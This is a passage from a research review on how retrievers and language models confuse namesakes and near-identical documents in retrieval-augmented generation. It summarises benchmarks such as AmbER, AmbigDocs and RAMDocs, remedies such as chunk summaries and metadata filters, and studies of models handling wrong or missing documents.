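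Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026), in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, measured the problem on made-up records of firms and people. One record places Horizon Technologies Limited at 28 King Street, London. The true match abbreviates the name and address to "Horizon Technologies Ltd" and "28 King St", while the false match keeps the full name but gives an address in Manchester. BGE, a popular embedding model, scored the true match at least 0.10 higher than the false one, on a scale where identical texts score 1, in only 60.9 percent of 2,000 such comparisons. After training on 6,130 similar examples, it did so in 98.6 percent. An embedding model can therefore learn which details separate one firm from another. Real records would probably be harder, since the test records followed the same templates as the training ones.

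### Famous namesakes

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues introduced the original test of how retrievers handle namesakes, AmbER (Ambiguous Entity Retrieval) sets, in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021). Each set contains queries about several entities with the same name, such as the president and the trombonist called Abe Lincoln. Chen and colleagues reasoned that finding the president's page proves little, because a retriever that always favours the most famous person would find it too. A retriever can tell the two apart only if it also finds the trombonist's page when the question is about him.

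They built the sets automatically from Wikidata. For each name, they used Wikipedia page views from October 2019 to identify the most famous entity. They then wrote question templates for kinds of fact that applied to only one entity in the set, such as a person's instrument or sports team. They could therefore ask "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", which has one answer, but not "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" This produced about 80,000 queries about people and things such as films, bands and companies, written as questions, claims to check and facts to fill in.

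Chen and colleagues tested four retrievers. TF-IDF is a word-matching method similar to BM25, and DPR compares embeddings. The other two, BLINK and Bootleg, are entity linkers that they used to rank Wikipedia pages. The table gives the results for questions about people, in percent.

| Retriever | Right page first: most famous person | Right page first: other people | Namesake ranked above right page: most famous person | Namesake ranked above right page: other people |
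|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 27.9 | 76.1 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 27.0 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 3.7 | 28.7 |

The last two columns show what Chen and colleagues call entity confusion, the share of queries for which a page about a namesake ranked above the right page. That share was at least twice as high for the less famous entities, both people and things, with every retriever and on every task.

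Entity confusion explains only some of DPR's failures. DPR put the wrong page first for 92.1 percent of questions about less famous people, but it ranked a namesake above the right person for only 27.0 percent. Most of its errors would therefore have occurred even without namesakes. Bootleg put the wrong page first for 40.9 percent of these questions and ranked a namesake above the right person for 28.7 percent. As retrievers improve, namesakes may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

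The queries were clear enough for humans. Seven people picked the right page from three options for about 120 queries in total. They were right on every query about people and on 97.9 percent of queries about things, while the retrievers scored between 43 and 80 percent. The models that answered from the pages were not the main cause of the gap either. On questions about things, a model given the right page scored 85.1 for the most famous entity and 81.8 for the others. With only the 20 pages that DPR found, its scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4.

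The bias may arise because encoders start from language models, whose training text mentions famous people more often. This can't explain why TF-IDF, which has no such training, has the same bias. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous entities have longer Wikipedia pages, on which the query words occur more often.

#### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Later experiments suggest that embedding models developed since 2021 have reduced the problem without removing it. Yamada and colleagues used EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions with many obscure subjects, and counted how often the first 20 results included a passage with the answer. DPR found such a passage for 56.8 percent of the questions, and BM25, which matches words, did so for 71.2 percent. Three newer embedding models of similar size scored between 70.8 and 72.4 percent, about the same as BM25. When Yamada and colleagues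 gave one of these models extra information about each entity named in the text, its score rose from 71.0 to 76.8 percent.

Some entities are hard to find even without competition from namesakes. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested eight retrievers, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding and NV-Embed. For each entity, they used the descriptions of related entities as queries. For example, the description of Romanesque architecture served as a query for a St. Martin's Church built in that style. They recorded whether the target ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates, when none of the other candidates had a direct link to the query. Random ranking would succeed about 6 percent of the time. Contriever, an older embedding model, succeeded 11 percent of the time on average. Other models did much better, but all of them regularly missed some entities. The misses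 were partly predictable from an entity's embedding alone, so they did not depend only on the choice of query.

*"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested how shared names affect search, using the titles of AI papers. Of the 144,523 papers in its collection whose titles begin with a name and a colon, 19.5 percent share that name with another paper, and 148 are called PRISM. The study compared 1,400 papers that have namesakes with 1,400 similar papers that don't. Each query consisted of the paper's name and three words from its abstract, such as "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic" for a PRISM that analyses images of blood cells. When BM25 searched the titles, it ranked the right paper first for 85.1 percent of the papers with unique names and 59.4 percent of those with shared names. With an embedding model called E5 and an index that included the abstracts,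 the figures were 94.8 and 87.9 percent.

The gap shrank from 25.7 to 6.9 percentage points. It was 15.3 points when E5 searched only the titles, although E5 then put the right paper first less often than BM25 did, for both shared and unique names. Adding the abstracts to the index removed another 8.4 points. Adding abstracts would help real searches less, because the three extra words in each query came from those same abstracts. None of these later experiments compares the most famous holder of a name with the others, so they don't show how much remains of the gap that Chen and colleagues found. E5 is a fairly small model from 2022, and the strongest current models may do better.

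### Documents that are nearly identical

Extra words in a question help only if they fit one candidate better than another. For papers with exactly one namesake, Ning and colleagues found that MiniLM, a small embedding model, chose the right paper 85.9 percent of the time if the two were on different topics, but only 61.0 percent if they were on the same topic. Guessing would give 50 percent. For example, two papers called AutoInit are both about setting the starting values of neural networks. The extra words in the question, "exploding", "initialization" and "vanishing", came from the abstract of one, but every method that searched only by title and scored each title separately chose the other.

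Legal documents have this problem on a large scale because lawyers reuse standard wording. Reuter and colleagues measured it with what they call document-level retrieval mismatch, the proportion of retrieved chunks that don't come from the document with the answer. If a retriever returns eight chunks and two are from the right contract, the mismatch is 75 percent. On non-disclosure agreements, with 362 documents to search, the mismatch was over 95 percent. Choosing chunks at random from 362 documents of equal length would give 99.7 percent, so the retriever was not much better than chance at finding the agreement named in the question.

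Some of the measured mismatch may be unavoidable, because Reuter and colleagues retrieved between 1 and 64 chunks per question, and a short agreement may not have 64. Some answers may also be right even when mismatch is high, because a single chunk from the right agreement may be enough, but the model then has to pick out that chunk from many similar ones.

Similar passages can also occur within a single law. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) mentions two sections of a Thai tax code that both cover charges for late payment but differ in scope. The difference depends on the chapter each section belongs to, so a chunk that contains only the section's text doesn't show it.

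Search is more likely to return documents about the wrong thing when the collection is large. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, indexed the risk sections of annual reports from 5,210 companies, split into 508,714 chunks. When he asked what manufacturing and supply-chain risks the drug maker Moderna had disclosed, the top eight chunks came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. All of them discussed supply-chain risk. The same question had worked when the index held only one month of filings, probably because fewer companies in it discussed the topic. Amin used a small encoder that could process only part of each chunk, so a stronger one might do better. But even a perfect encoder can't recover a company's name from text that leaves it out, and most companies call themselves "we" in these reports.

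### Chunks that have lost their subject

Writers name their subject once and then use "the company", "the Recipient", "he" or "it". A reader with the whole document can easily find the name, but a chunk may not include it, so the text that answers a question often doesn't identify who or what it is about.

For example, the answer to the question about Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement is in a clause that exempts information if it "is independently developed by or for the Recipient". The clause doesn't contain the name Evelozcity, which appears in the heading of the agreement. Suppose a retriever scores chunks by two query words, "Evelozcity" and "independently", and a chunk that contains a word gets that word's full rarity value once. In an invented collection of 10,000 chunks, the company's name occurs in 10 and is worth 6.9 points, while "independently" occurs in 400 and is worth 3.2.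 The last column shows what happens if every chunk also carries a line naming the parties to its agreement, with the word values held fixed for simplicity.

| Chunk | Original score | Score with the parties' names added |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of Evelozcity's agreement | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Evelozcity's clause on independent development | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| The same clause in another company's agreement | 3.2 | 3.2 |

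Before the names are added, the chunk with the answer ties with the same clause in every other agreement. Only the heading stands out, and it names the right company but doesn't answer the question. After the names are added, the right clause ranks first by a wide margin.

An embedding retriever has the same difficulty, and may do worse if it gives a rare company name little weight. The ROI Corporation heading retrieved for this question is "Non-disclosure agreement for prospective purchasers", and the question also contains "Non-Disclosure Agreement".

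Many systems break a complicated question into smaller ones and search for each in turn, and these smaller questions can also lose their subject. A question about the birthplace of a film's director might become "Who directed the film?" followed by "Where was he born?", and the second doesn't tell the retriever who "he" is. Lee and Lim (2026), in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, had a model write each new question only after it had answered the previous one, so that the second question would already include the director's name. On two of three test sets, this improved the answers by 4.4 points out of 100 compared with adding missing names afterwards. On the third, where most questions needed only two steps, it was slightly worse.

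### Putting the name back

The simplest fix is to add a description of the document to every chunk before indexing it. In Reuter and colleagues' version, which they call summary-augmented chunking, a language model writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the software places it at the start of every chunk from that document. The summary of Evelozcity's agreement names the company and describes the agreement as protecting information shared during a meeting. With this summary added, the retriever found the clause on independent development.

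Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document. With the settings that Reuter and colleagues preferred, that share still averaged 19 percent over result lists of different lengths, and the results contained only 42 percent of the relevant text on average.

Reuter and colleagues tried two ways to improve on this. First, they worked with legal experts on instructions for summaries listing the details that distinguish one agreement from another, such as duration and governing law. These summaries did no better overall. In the Evelozcity case, they led the search to the right agreement, but to its introduction instead of the clause. The researchers suspect that a dense summary can obscure the content of the chunk, since the encoder has to compress both into one list of numbers. Second, they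 combined embeddings with BM25. When BM25 made up three quarters of the score, mismatch fell from 19.3 to 18.2 percent, but the share of relevant text found also fell, from 41.8 to 36.6 percent. Matching words in the summaries helped find the right document but was less useful for finding the right passage inside it.

Reuter and colleagues describe contextual retrieval, a method from the AI company Anthropic that gives each chunk its own explanatory text instead of a summary shared by all chunks of the document. For the Evelozcity clause, this text could name the company and explain that the clause is an exception to the duty of confidentiality. The drawback is that a document with 100 chunks needs 100 explanations instead of one summary.

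A law's own structure can supply the missing context without a language model. Singh and colleagues cut legal texts at section boundaries and start each chunk with its location, such as "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6". They also add the text of other provisions that the section refers to, and combine embeddings with BM25. On questions about contracts and privacy policies, the first eight results contained 48.2 percent of the relevant text, compared with 23.6 percent for the best of the simpler methods they tried. They changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the location labels. When they broke down their results on India's code of criminal procedure, the new way of preparing chunks accounted for 88 percent of the improvement, and the combined search for the rest.

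#### Naming the subject when the model reads

Even when a search finds the right text, the model may not be able to identify whom it is about. In an example from Lee and Lim, a search for the year Daniel Day-Lewis won an Oscar returns two sentences that begin "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor", one about Day-Lewis and the other about Tom Hanks. Their system, DER-RAG, uses a language model to identify the main subject of each passage in advance. After the search, it places that name in front of each retrieved sentence, so the model receives "Daniel Day-Lewis: He won…". The searchable text doesn't change, so the method is easy to add to an existing system, but the added names can't help the retriever find the right sentence.

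On three sets of questions that each require several facts, adding the names to the same retrieved sentences raised the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2, 9.1 and 5.2 percentage points. In a stricter experiment, Lee and Lim skipped the search and gave the model all the passages supplied with each question, including the correct ones. Splitting these passages into sentences lowered the score for word overlap with the correct answer by 2.2 to 2.9 points out of 100, and then adding the names raised it by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The share of exactly correct answers changed by no more than 2 percentage points, and fell slightly on one set.

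So the added names mostly make up for the damage that splitting causes. A system that passes whole paragraphs to the model has less to gain from them. The method also assigns one subject to each passage, which will mislabel a sentence about somebody else. If a paragraph about Daniel Day-Lewis includes a sentence that begins "He directed the film," where "he" is Jim Sheridan, the label would wrongly attribute Sheridan's work to Day-Lewis. All three test sets come from Wikipedia, where most paragraphs have a clear main subject, so the risk may be greater with emails or meeting notes.

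### Filtering by identity

Adding names improves the odds of finding the right document, but the retriever still ranks by resemblance. A metadata filter first excludes every document whose metadata doesn't match, so the retriever ranks only what is left. Metadata is information stored alongside a document's text, such as the customer, product version or date it concerns. With a filter for Moderna, chunks from NVIDIA can't appear, even if they closely match a question about supply chains.

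Amin's experiment shows how much this could help, although he didn't test a filter as such. He compared ordinary embedding search with a system that looked up a company's official identification number in a database and then fetched text only from that company's filings. He asked each system five questions about what a particular company had disclosed, three times each. The database system passed all 15 attempts, and embedding search passed 3. Embedding search's other 12 attempts named the right company and risks but failed because they cited no filing, so the test doesn't show that embedding search led to false answers. Amin expects that a filter on the identification number would fix most of these failures.

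The filter has to use an identifier, because filtering by name can bring the namesakes back. In another part of the experiment, a language model wrote its own database queries to find the companies where a person was a director or officer. It searched by surname and merged three people called Lozano. All six confidently false answers in the study were of this kind. They became more common after Amin gave the model a better description of the database, because it then attempted questions it had previously declined.

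Filters also need each document to be labeled with every entity it concerns, and many collections lack these labels. The system must then work out which entity the question refers to, which is the entity linking problem again, often with only a short question as evidence. A mistake here does more damage than a poor ranking. A filter set to the wrong customer removes the right document altogether, while a poor ranking may put it in tenth place, where a longer list of results would still include it.

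### When the right document does not exist

All of these repairs help the system find a document only if it is in the collection. If Evelozcity's agreement is missing from the collection in the earlier table, another company's clause ranks first with a score of 3.2. Adding the parties' names doesn't change this, because there is no Evelozcity chunk to rank above that clause. The system still returns a full list of results.

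Missing documents are common, especially for obscure subjects. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* tested search methods on 500 questions about little-known entities, using 500,000 passages, about 2 percent of English Wikipedia. None of the methods found the answer to any question. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examined 1,200 wrong answers to questions about pictures. In 26 percent of them, the entity was absent from the collection, so a better retriever would not have helped. In another 12 percent, the entity was present but the search missed it.

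A minimum score can guard against false matches, but it is difficult to set. In the invented example, a cutoff of 5 would reject the other company's clause. But BM25 scores depend on the words in the question, and for a question without rare words, even a perfect match might score only 3. Embedding scores have a fixed scale, but true and false matches can have very similar scores. In the comparisons by Narayana and colleagues, the untrained BGE model failed to score the true match at least 0.10 above the false one in nearly four out of ten cases, so a cutoff that rejects most false matches would also reject many true ones.

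A filter is more useful here because it returns an empty list if no document has Evelozcity's identifier. This is the closest search comes to a NIL verdict. An empty list can still mislead if the labels are incomplete. Amin's database, for example, takes its lists of subsidiaries from annual reports, and US rules allow companies to leave out minor ones. A search for such a subsidiary may find nothing even though the firm exists.

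## What do models do when the documents describe a namesake?

When a search returns documents about several things with the same name, language models often give facts about one without saying which, or combine facts about several into one answer. When all the documents were about something else, models in some experiments mostly kept to facts they could state correctly without documents, but in another experiment they abandoned more than half of such facts. Most experiments on wrong documents use false or irrelevant text rather than true documents about a namesake, so their results apply only partly to referent confusion.

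### Several namesakes at once

The main test is AmbigDocs, the 2024 benchmark with the question about "ACL". Lee and colleagues started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles on things that share a name. For each name, they looked for two 100-word passages about different entities that shared a run of four to nine words, a sign that the passages covered similar topics without being near copies. GPT-4, and later a smaller model trained on its output, then wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. For example, the primary use of Lake Whitney is water supply if the lake is the one in Connecticut, and flood control if it is the one in Texas. The researchers then searched for answers about any other entities with the same name.

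This produced 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. When the researchers checked 100 of the questions, they found faults in 6.

Each of the five models tested received a question with up to five passages in random order and was told to answer only from those passages. Each passage came with the title of its article, such as "Lake Whitney (Texas)", which was usually enough to tell the namesakes apart.

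One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy for about a year from December 1929. Lee and colleagues sort answers into five types, and the models produced four of them for this question:

- The complete answer came from GPT-4, which gave both men's full names and dates.
- A partial answer names the entities it covers but leaves out at least one. Mistral-7B gave only Felix Grundy's dates, with his full name.
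- An ambiguous answer gives facts about one entity under the shared name. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B wrote that "Senator Grundy" served from 1829 to 1838.
- The merged answer came from Llama-2-7B, which wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, as if one man had served two terms a century apart.
- No answer means that the model abstained.

The table shows how often each model gave each type of answer, in percent, on 7,220 questions (500 for GPT-4). The last two columns show what changed when the prompt also included two worked examples with complete answers.

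| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer | Complete, with examples | Merged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 3.1 | 58.6 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 2.0 | 43.5 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 18.6 |

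Each model merged entities in about one answer in five. The worked examples raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 points, which suggests that it struggled partly because the original instructions didn't mention that several entities might share the name. But the examples barely changed how often the other four models merged entities.

Larger models did not always do better. Llama-2-13B gave complete answers half as often as the smaller Llama-2-7B. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may lean towards one namesake because they have absorbed more facts in training.

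The models seldom invented material. At least 84 percent of the words in their answers came from the passages, so the trouble was mostly that they left facts out or failed to say whose they were. To measure this, Lee and colleagues use a score that averages over the m entities with the name:

score = (1/m) × Σ (share of the entity's distinguishing name in the answer × share of the entity's correct answer in the answer)

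GPT-4's answer about Senator Grundy scores 1. Mistral's answer scores 1 for Felix Grundy and 0 for Joseph R. Grundy, for an average of 0.5. GPT-3.5's answer gives dates that are right for Felix Grundy but scores 0 because it doesn't include the word "Felix".

On this measure, GPT-4 averaged 0.82 when it received one passage and 0.47 when it received the passages together. GPT-3.5 fell further, from 0.76 to 0.23. This measure exaggerates the drops, because with one passage the shared name alone counted as naming the entity. On a simpler measure that ignores names and counts only correct answers, GPT-4 still fell from 0.86 to 0.63 and GPT-3.5 from 0.80 to 0.39. The models could usually find each answer in its own passage, but often failed to report all of them when they received the passages together.

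Real search results made the task harder. When the researchers added other search results to bring each set to five passages, GPT-4's score fell from 0.47 to 0.36. When they used search results alone, an average of only 1.2 of the five passages came from the set with known answers, and the score fell to 0.27.

### One life from several people

Longer texts give a model more chances to combine people. Chiang and Lee describe a biography of "Dick Hanley" that mixed a swimmer with an American football figure. They collected 500 names shared by several people from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, they gave models five retrieved passages with their titles and asked for a biography with citations.

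One generated biography describes John Hemming, a British historian and explorer born in Vancouver. It then says he attended Clapham Grammar School, which a different John Hemming attended, and has a physics degree from Oxford, which a third John Hemming earned. Wikipedia supports every statement, but only 71 percent of them are true of a single man. Other biographies distinguish between namesakes. One describes Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Mormon church born in 1838, and then, as a separate person, a Pennsylvania congressman born in 1920.

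When human annotators checked whether each biography's facts belonged to the same person, two open models, Llama-2-13B and Tulu-2-13B, scored 8 to 16 percent lower than under the usual measure. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did much better than the four open models in the study, although GPT-3.5 gave the fewest complete answers on AmbigDocs. GPT-3.5 often gave only one answer on AmbigDocs, which counts as partial at best. The same habit may have helped it with biographies, because a model can get full marks on Chiang and Lee's measure by writing about one namesake and ignoring the rest.

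### Namesakes mixed with false documents

Search results can also contain false or irrelevant pages, which need different treatment from pages about namesakes. If two pages give different birth years for the same person, at least one is wrong, but if the pages are about two different people, a system should report both years.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a benchmark that combines these problems in 500 questions adapted from AmbigDocs. In one example, documents about Michael Jordan give his birth year as 1963, 1956 or 1998. The year 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, while 1998 is false. The false documents are real web pages in which the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents,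 of which 1.7 are false, irrelevant or of poor quality. Between one and three documents support each valid answer, so a model that chooses the majority answer will miss some namesakes.

The best standard method, using Llama 3.3 70B, reached an exact-match score of only 32.6 out of 100. Wang and colleagues propose having a separate copy of the model answer from each document alone. Another copy compares the answers and writes a summary, which the others can use to revise their answers over several rounds. This stops the model from overlooking a single page about the professor among several about the basketball player. On AmbigDocs, the method scored 11.5 points higher with GPT-4o-mini than giving the model all the documents at once. With Llama 3.3, it scored 11.4 points higher than an earlier method for filtering documents. But it still falls well short on RAMDocs, especially when some answers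 have more support than others.

These scores don't show how much the problem has shrunk since AmbigDocs appeared. The three models that Wang and colleagues tested all came out in 2024. RAMDocs also adds false documents and uses a different measure, so its 32.6 isn't comparable with GPT-4's 38.9 percent of complete answers. The entity linking tests by Polat and colleagues provide better evidence of progress, since the much newer GPT-5.4-mini usually chose correctly between a famous entity and a lesser-known namesake. But the prompt in those tests listed the candidates and asked the model to choose, whereas the question about Senator Grundy doesn't indicate that the name could refer to two people.

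### When no document is about the right thing

A model has a different problem when the search returns only wrong documents. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They asked Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. It correctly answered Steve Burton without documents, but got the question wrong after receiving a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who shares the character's first name and is known for playing Cooper Barrett.

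Most of their experiments used unrelated passages instead of namesakes. A random passage lowered accuracy on all five of their question sets, and even the top result from a Google search lowered it on two. Training these 2023 models on about 1,000 more examples, some with relevant passages and some with irrelevant ones, largely removed the loss of accuracy from random passages.

#### Wrong provisions of the right law

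Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, tested how a model answers when the documents come from the right law but are mostly the wrong articles. These articles are near misses rather than namesakes, but the problem resembles that of contracts that differ in only a few details. The test uses 300 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams for Polish lawyers. Each question names the act it concerns, and the official key gives the article that contains the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had to choose an answer and cite the article that supports it.

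| Articles supplied | Correct article cited |
|---|---|
| The correct article | 70.3% |
| None | 47.0% |
| Random articles from the right act | 37.7% |
| Random articles | 25.3% |

The model gave fewer correct citations with the near-miss articles than with no articles. It lost 46 correct citations that it had given without documents and gained 18 new ones. Some of the gains were probably luck, since the random selection put the right article among the first ten for 8 percent of questions.

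Cengiz concludes that plausible but incorrect provisions displaced what the model had learned in training. But random articles did even more harm, and most of those must have been less plausible, so plausibility can't be the whole explanation. The model may have tended to cite from whatever it received.

The test provides little evidence about whether wrong articles also lead to wrong answers. The model answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly without documents and 94.3 percent with the correct article. Each question had only three options, so the model could often eliminate the wrong ones without consulting the law.

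#### Text that contradicts what the model knows

Other researchers have used documents that are simply false. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. The models then received three passages with each question. Some passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote others to contradict the correct answer. The table shows how often the models failed to repeat a correct answer they had given without documents.

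| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

With three false passages, both models lost more than half of their correct answers. But they also lost about 40 percent when all the passages came from Wikipedia, so the false text explains only part of the loss, about 14 of the 42 lost answers for GPT-4o.

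The models didn't state their confidence, so Yigit-Sert judged it from their wording, scoring an answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o gave more wrong answers with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia, and those wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers with Wikipedia passages must have averaged below 0.4, which means that at least six in ten were hedged. Many of them may have been statements that the passages didn't settle the matter.

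One example comes close to a confusion of namesakes. The question describes a Republican politician and businessman and asks, "His name is Donald what?" The model answered Rumsfeld without documents and when two of the three passages were false, but it answered Trump when all three were false.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term context compliance for cases in which a document determines the answer even though it conflicts with what the model learned in training. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who created the AmbER sets.) They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA, each with the most common misconception as its only document. The model got 15.0 percent right. But they didn't run the same questions without the document, and TruthfulQA's questions invite mistakes, so some of the errors would probably have happened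 anyway.

Their other experiment is more relevant to referent confusion. They had Gemini alter the documents for 2,250 questions in one of four ways, such as changing a date or replacing one entity with another. The table gives Gemini's accuracy on the questions where it had replaced an entity in the documents.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 43.7% |
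| The altered document, with ordinary instructions | 58.4% |
| The altered document, with an instruction to override it if it conflicts with established facts | 79.3% |
| The altered document, with a five-step procedure | 88.0% |

An altered document was still more useful than none, probably because much of its text remained true and sometimes contained the answer. An accurate page about a namesake differs because most of it is about somebody else.

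In the five-step procedure, the model states the answer that the document implies, states its own answer, compares the two, identifies the claim behind any conflict, and resolves the conflict. This made the model much better at resisting the altered documents, but its accuracy with unaltered documents fell from 84.9 to 67.2 percent, perhaps because it now sometimes rejected correct ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested three Claude models from Anthropic. With ordinary instructions, these models answered between 76.0 and 79.4 percent of questions correctly across all four kinds of alteration, compared with 63.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap doesn't prove that the Claude models are harder to mislead, because Gemini wrote the alterations and they may have been especially likely to mislead Gemini.

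#### Declining to answer

If the documents don't contain the answer, the best a system can do is often to say so. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using questions from the records of Chinese business systems in fields such as law, medicine and energy. In 227 cases, the documents covered the right topic but lacked the necessary information, so these cases don't test namesakes either. Only 12 of them occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the rest.

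The 13 models rarely declined to answer. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 10 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 42.7 percent. Models that reason before they answer generally did better. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B declined 18 percentage points more often than the standard version.

In 157 of the cases, the prompt included rules for handling evidence, such as how to report missing information or cite sources. Only 2 of the 13 models had a significantly better refusal rate with these rules, but all 13 were significantly better at pointing out contradictions between documents. Miao and colleagues suggest that contradictions are easier because they appear in the text, whereas a model has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. They didn't assign the rules at random, so other differences between the cases may have affected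 the comparison.

They go too far in treating a failure to decline as a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. The model might have given a true answer from its training, and the test would still count it as a failure because the answer wasn't in the documents.

#### Keeping to the right fact

In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions drawn from recent Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite. Eight models received the top five documents from an ordinary search, with a prompt that encouraged them to answer "I don't know" when appropriate.

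The most relevant cases are questions that a model could answer correctly without documents, but for which the search missed at least one of the pages it should have found. GPT-5 still answered 87.9 percent of these questions correctly, GPT-4.1 answered 68.9 percent, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered 90.0 percent. When the search succeeded, GPT-5 scored 96.9 percent, which is 9 points higher, and GPT-4.1 scored 97.4 percent, which is 28.5 points higher.

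Some of these searches were less poor than they seem. On questions a model couldn't answer without documents, it still got between 40 and 54 percent right when the search missed a required page. Other pages in the results must often have contained the answer or a strong clue. Part of what looks like resistance to wrong documents may therefore be models using helpful ones.

The models also used the option to decline. Across all questions where the search failed, GPT-5 declined 26.5 percent and answered 18.1 percent wrongly. Llama 3.3 70B declined 52 percent, the most of any model, and Llama 4 Scout gave the most wrong answers, at 36.6 percent. Do and colleagues also gave two of the models more documents. Those models declined less often, so they gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

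The same benchmark also provides contrary evidence, from 200 questions in which the researchers deliberately changed a detail, such as a country, a date or a person's surname. Under their rules, a question about Cristiano Ronaldo would become one about "C. Smith". If the search then returns an accurate document about Ronaldo and the model answers from it, the model has applied Ronaldo's facts to Smith. This is referent confusion, even though the two don't share a surname.

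The correct response was to say that the question rested on a false premise. With search results, GPT-4.1 did so for 2.8 percent of these questions and GPT-5 for 50.5 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, which readily declined to answer when the search failed, did so for only 5 percent. The results don't report changed surnames separately, so the rate for people could be higher or lower. A wrong surname may also be the user's mistake, in which case a helpful system would point it out and then answer about Ronaldo.

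### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are measured the same way. The 37.7 percent in the Polish test covers all 300 questions, while the favourable result from Do and colleagues covers only questions that a model could already answer. Without documents, Gemini cited the right article for 141 of the Polish questions. With the near-miss articles, it still cited the right one for 95 of those 141, or 67 percent, close to GPT-4.1's 69 percent on the Wikipedia questions. The table shows this comparison where possible.

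| Study | Wrong documents | True namesakes? | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Results of a search that missed a required page | No | 68–90% |
| Cengiz | Random articles from the right act | No, a near miss | 67% |
| Yigit-Sert | Three false passages | No | 43–44% |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents with altered details | No | Not measured |
| Miao and colleagues | Related documents that lack the answer | No | Not measured |

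The remaining differences may depend on whether the document contains something that looks like an answer. The false passages were written to answer the question, and models often repeated them. An irrelevant search result usually contains nothing to repeat. If a user asks for the name of a football coach and the page doesn't mention one, a model can only rely on its training or decline to answer. In the Polish test, any article could pass for a legal basis, which might explain why even random ones did harm. A page about a namesake also contains details that could look like answers, such as a birth date, a school and an employer. True namesakes may therefore mislead models more than ordinary search failures do, though none of these five experiments tested this.

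Instructions and scoring also affect the results. Do and colleagues invited the models to say "I don't know", while Yigit-Sert told them to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted and didn't mention declining. Models may still rarely decline when permitted to, as the business cases show. But each of those cases came with about eight instructions, on matters such as format and style, whereas the Wikipedia questions needed only a short fact. Scoring also differs, in that a model that ignores the documents and answers correctly from its training passes the Wikipedia test but fails the business one.

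What probably matters most is whether the model learned about the entity in training, because it can keep to a fact only if it has already learned it. That is likely for a famous politician and very unlikely for a customer, a private contract or an obscure namesake. For these, a model given the wrong document has to detect the mismatch from the document and the question alone. In the closest test of this, again by Polat and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini chose a wrong entity more often than it rejected them all when the right one was missing from the list.

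## Why does the model not notice?

There are three main explanations for why a model applies a namesake's facts to the person in the question. It may not represent the two people separately. It may represent them separately but not use the distinction when it answers. Or its training may have made it rely on whatever text it receives. For well-documented entities, the evidence favours the second explanation and gives some support to the third. But most experiments on models' internals used questions without documents, and the few with documents used irrelevant or distracting text rather than accurate pages about namesakes.

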